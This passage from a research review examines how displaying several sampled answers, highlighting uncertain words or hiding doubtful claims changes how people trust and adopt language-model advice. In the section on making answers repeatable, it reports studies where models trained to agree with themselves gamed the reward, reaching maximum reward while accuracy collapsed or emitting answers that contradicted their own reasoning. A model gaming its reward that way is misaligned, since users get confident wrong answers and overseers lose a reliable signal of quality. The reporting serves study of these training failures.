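In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman tested whether seeing several answers changes how people view a model. They expected visible variation to make the model seem less like a person and more like a program that samples text, an idea that the video about machines in Chen and colleagues' experiment conveyed directly. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students. Each considered one question under three conditions: one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers in which software highlighted similar passages in the same colour. The four possible questions were who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, a logic puzzle, and how to balance work and life.

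After each condition, participants rated their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed. Neither showing ten answers nor highlighting them had a significant effect on these ratings, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also did not measure how often participants adopted right and wrong answers. The highlighting may have been a poor guide to conflicts because it marked similarities. Two sentences with the same structure could appear in the same colour even if they named different people as the answer.

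In interviews, participants drew opposite conclusions from the same display. One took varied answers to mean that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another thought they showed how much it knew. When the main answer stayed the same, one participant said, "I wouldn't even check Google."

The logic puzzle shows why that can be a mistake. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The question is who has an elder brother, and the answer is Clarissa. But eight of the ten GPT-4 answers printed in the paper begin by naming Keira, so a note that eight of ten samples agreed would have supported the wrong answer. Five of those eight also include the statement that Keira's brother must be younger than she is, so a program that flagged contradictions within each reply would have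 given a better warning than counting votes.

Other designs reduce repeated text. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, merged many samples into a graph in which shared wording forms one path that branches where the samples differ. They compared the graph with a plain list in three online experiments with 47, 44 and 40 people. The graph helped participants judge more accurately which of two sets of samples was more varied, but they identified specific differences better from the list. Finding a contradiction depends on such details, so people might use a graph to find where samples diverge and a list to read what each one claims. The experiments used open-ended text and did not test whether either display helps people find errors.

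### Effects on right and wrong answers

The trial that comes closest to measuring the value of such displays highlighted improbable tokens, not disagreement between samples. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 online workers answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers assigned them to one of four versions of the advice:

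- plain advice with an explanation
- the same advice with a sentence asking the reader to verify it
- the same advice with uncertain words highlighted, in pink if the token's probability was below about 61 percent and in red if it was below about 37 percent
- an explanation that implied the answer without stating it

The table gives results for the logic questions, where the advice was right half the time. It covers only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

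| Version of the advice | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting made participants 18 percentage points less likely to adopt wrong advice (*p* = 0.01), but also 14 points less likely to adopt right advice (*p* = 0.1). On these figures, it would increase the number of good decisions only if less than about 56 percent of the advice that differs from users' first answers were right. Participants also spent longer on highlighted advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

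The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice adopted (*p* = 0.04). This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so it didn't show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to read the explanations more carefully. But the result comes from two questions, and no version improved the ratio for the jars. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods it covered. In one of the reviewed studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

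Marking disagreement between samples could work better than marking improbable tokens. Differences in wording alone would not be marked, and the reader would have something to check, such as a different birth year. A note such as "three of ten samples give another year" is also easy to understand, whereas Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how the software chose which words to highlight. But when Lee and colleagues showed people conflicting passages without any marks, switching fell by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. Direct evidence is lacking. The 18 studies in the table by Blanchard and colleagues include tests of highlighting, disclaimers and source links, but no test of a display of sample disagreement.

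Clear marks may also lower users' trust in a model without changing how they use its text. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers used an interface that compared a model's answer with the scientific papers it was supposed to summarize, and flagged unsupported claims and omitted points. They used this interface for one editing task and an ordinary interface with source citations for another. They trusted the model significantly less after using the flags, but did not edit its text more heavily. *PaperTrail* attributes the lack of extra editing partly to time pressure and a cluttered screen. Flags for contradictions could fail in the same way, since users would still have to find out which statement was true.

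### Cost, reading load and false alarms

The software has to compare the extra samples as well as draw them. With 20 samples and 15 claims, RELIC would run its question-answering program 300 times. Reading ten replies of 180 words each would take a user about seven and a half minutes at 240 words a minute, and few people would do that for an everyday question.

Checking a single reply for contradictions avoids generating extra samples, but false alarms become more likely as the reply gets longer. A reply with ten statements has 45 pairs to compare, and one with thirty has 435. If the software wrongly flagged one consistent pair in 1,000, independently of the others, about 4 percent of ten-statement replies and about 35 percent of thirty-statement replies would contain a false alarm.

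False alarms also weaken the cue. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 66 contained a contradiction. Suppose the software finds 90 percent of real contradictions and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other answers. It would flag about 59 answers with a contradiction and 47 without one. Only about half of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 76 percent of those that really contain a contradiction. Showing the two statements side by side, instead of only a warning symbol, would let users dismiss some of the false alarms.

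Developers may also have a commercial reason to avoid these displays. In an experiment in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), adding web search results to a model's answers helped people detect its errors but lowered their ratings of the model. A company that judges its interface by user satisfaction could therefore count a useful warning as a failure.

### Hiding the doubtful parts

A developer can also use estimates of reliability to remove doubtful text before the user sees it. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared this with highlighting in a study of 148 people, who each answered questions about four generated biographies. One version highlighted the doubtful claims and another highlighted the reliable ones. A third replaced doubtful claims with "[..]", and a fourth made them vaguer, for example by changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s". Participants trusted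 the answers more when doubtful claims were deleted or made vaguer than in the other versions, and the answers didn't seem worse to them.

The higher trust was probably justified in this experiment, because human annotators had identified the doubtful claims and the researchers had checked the vaguer wording by hand. Software that relied on disagreement between samples would do less well. It would keep the error "Leominster", because most samples repeated it, and might delete a true detail that only a few samples mentioned. Readers would then see a biography that still contained the most consistent errors and didn't show which claims had varied between samples.

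### Making answers repeatable

Developers can also remove variation entirely, using the methods described earlier. Testers can then reproduce errors that customers report, companies can review an answer once and know what later customers will read, and two people who send the same prompt get the same advice. Some of the researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed were building products for the public and regarded randomness as a liability, but they did not think consistency required identical wording.

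Fixing the random choices makes the model repeat the same sample without making that sample more likely to be right. Training can change the probabilities themselves. In one method, which needs no answer key, the software samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the model for every sample that matches it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward pushes the probability of the model's likeliest answer toward 100 percent, whether or not that answer is right. In the earlier example with options A, B and C, enough of this training would make every run give A, even if the right answer were C.

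Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make its answers more consistent without making them more accurate. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model improved at first, but then its accuracy collapsed while its reward rose to the maximum, because it was generating nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement among samples grew much faster when the reward came from majority votes than when it came from correct answers, but without a matching gain in accuracy.

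*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained this way on science problems. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave "0" as its final answer. It also gave "0" for the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Training had made the responses agree with one another, but each final answer now contradicted the reasoning before it. A user who could read the reasoning might notice this, but one who saw only the final answer would see "0" every time.

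These failures don't show that training for agreement is always harmful. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes methods that intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the samples. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in majority votes have something in common across a batch of questions, to determine when the votes can replace checked answers. Errors with nothing in common should partly cancel out when the software combines many questions into one update. Rewarding variety can also keep rare answers available. But *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a method that treats all answers alike leaves their ranking unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong majority.

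Ordinary training can reduce variation as a side effect. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten samples per question from the model Qwen3-14B before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions and match human preferences, and used software to group the answers. All ten answers fell into one group on 1 percent of the questions before this training and on 28.5 percent afterwards. In a larger test, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share of such questions only from 62 to 38 percent. Users who repeat one of these questions get no warning that the answer may be unreliable, although the token probabilities still contained a weak signal. The size of the effect is uncertain, because it depended heavily on how the software grouped the answers, and some other models showed almost no effect. The tests covered only open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

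### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems each answer 20 percent of questions wrongly. System A is always wrong on the same 20 percent and always right on the rest. System B is always right on 60 percent of questions and wrong half the time on the other 40 percent, independently on each run. Each question has only one plausible wrong answer. If a user asks B one of its unreliable questions twice, there is a 25 percent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that both answers are wrong and a 50 percent chance that one is right and one is wrong. The table gives the results over all questions.

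| Result of asking twice | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 80% | 70% |
| Answers disagree | 0% | 20% |
| Both answers wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Right when the answers agree | 80% | 87.5% |

Asking A the same question twice never exposes an error. A user who asks B twice and looks up every conflict in a reliable source is wrong on 10 percent of questions, half as many as with A. Without such a source, a user who picks one of B's conflicting answers at random is still wrong on 20 percent. If the user asked five times, B would give the same wrong answer every time on only 1.25 percent of questions, but its answers would conflict on 37.5 percent, and the user would have to look up all of those.

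If a developer made B always repeat whichever answer it first picked at random, B would always be right on about half of its unreliable questions and always wrong on the rest. It would then behave like A. People who ask once would see as many errors as before, but people who ask twice and look up the answer when the responses conflict would adopt twice as many wrong answers. Greater consistency therefore helps users judge answers only if errors also fall. In this example, people who check this way would adopt fewer wrong answers from a perfectly consistent system than from the original B only if that system were wrong on less than 10 percent of questions.

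A strong reply to this argument is that variation is itself a defect for anyone who asks only once. Two patients could ask B whether they can safely combine two drugs and get opposite answers, and neither would know that the other answer exists. B's errors are also harder to fix. A tester who asks each of 100 questions once will find about 20 errors in either system. Those are all of A's errors, but B will have answered about 20 more questions correctly by chance and may get them wrong the next day.

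Reducing errors also helps people who ask a question only once, and they probably far outnumber those who repeat one. If users repeated only one in 20 of their questions to B, and looked up the answer whenever its two answers conflicted, they would adopt wrong answers on 19.5 percent of all questions. They would adopt slightly fewer from a perfectly consistent system that was wrong on 19 percent, even though repeating a question would never reveal its errors. But this comparison treats all questions as equally important, and people may be most likely to check the answers that matter most to them.

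A developer could partly meet both groups' needs by sampling several answers in the background, showing everyone the most common one, and reporting when the samples disagree. Patients who asked about the same drugs would then usually get the same answer, with a warning if it was unstable. Users would still get no warning about errors that the model repeats in every sample, and reporting that all the samples agreed could make those errors more persuasive, as agreement between separate verdicts did for the people judging used-car prices.
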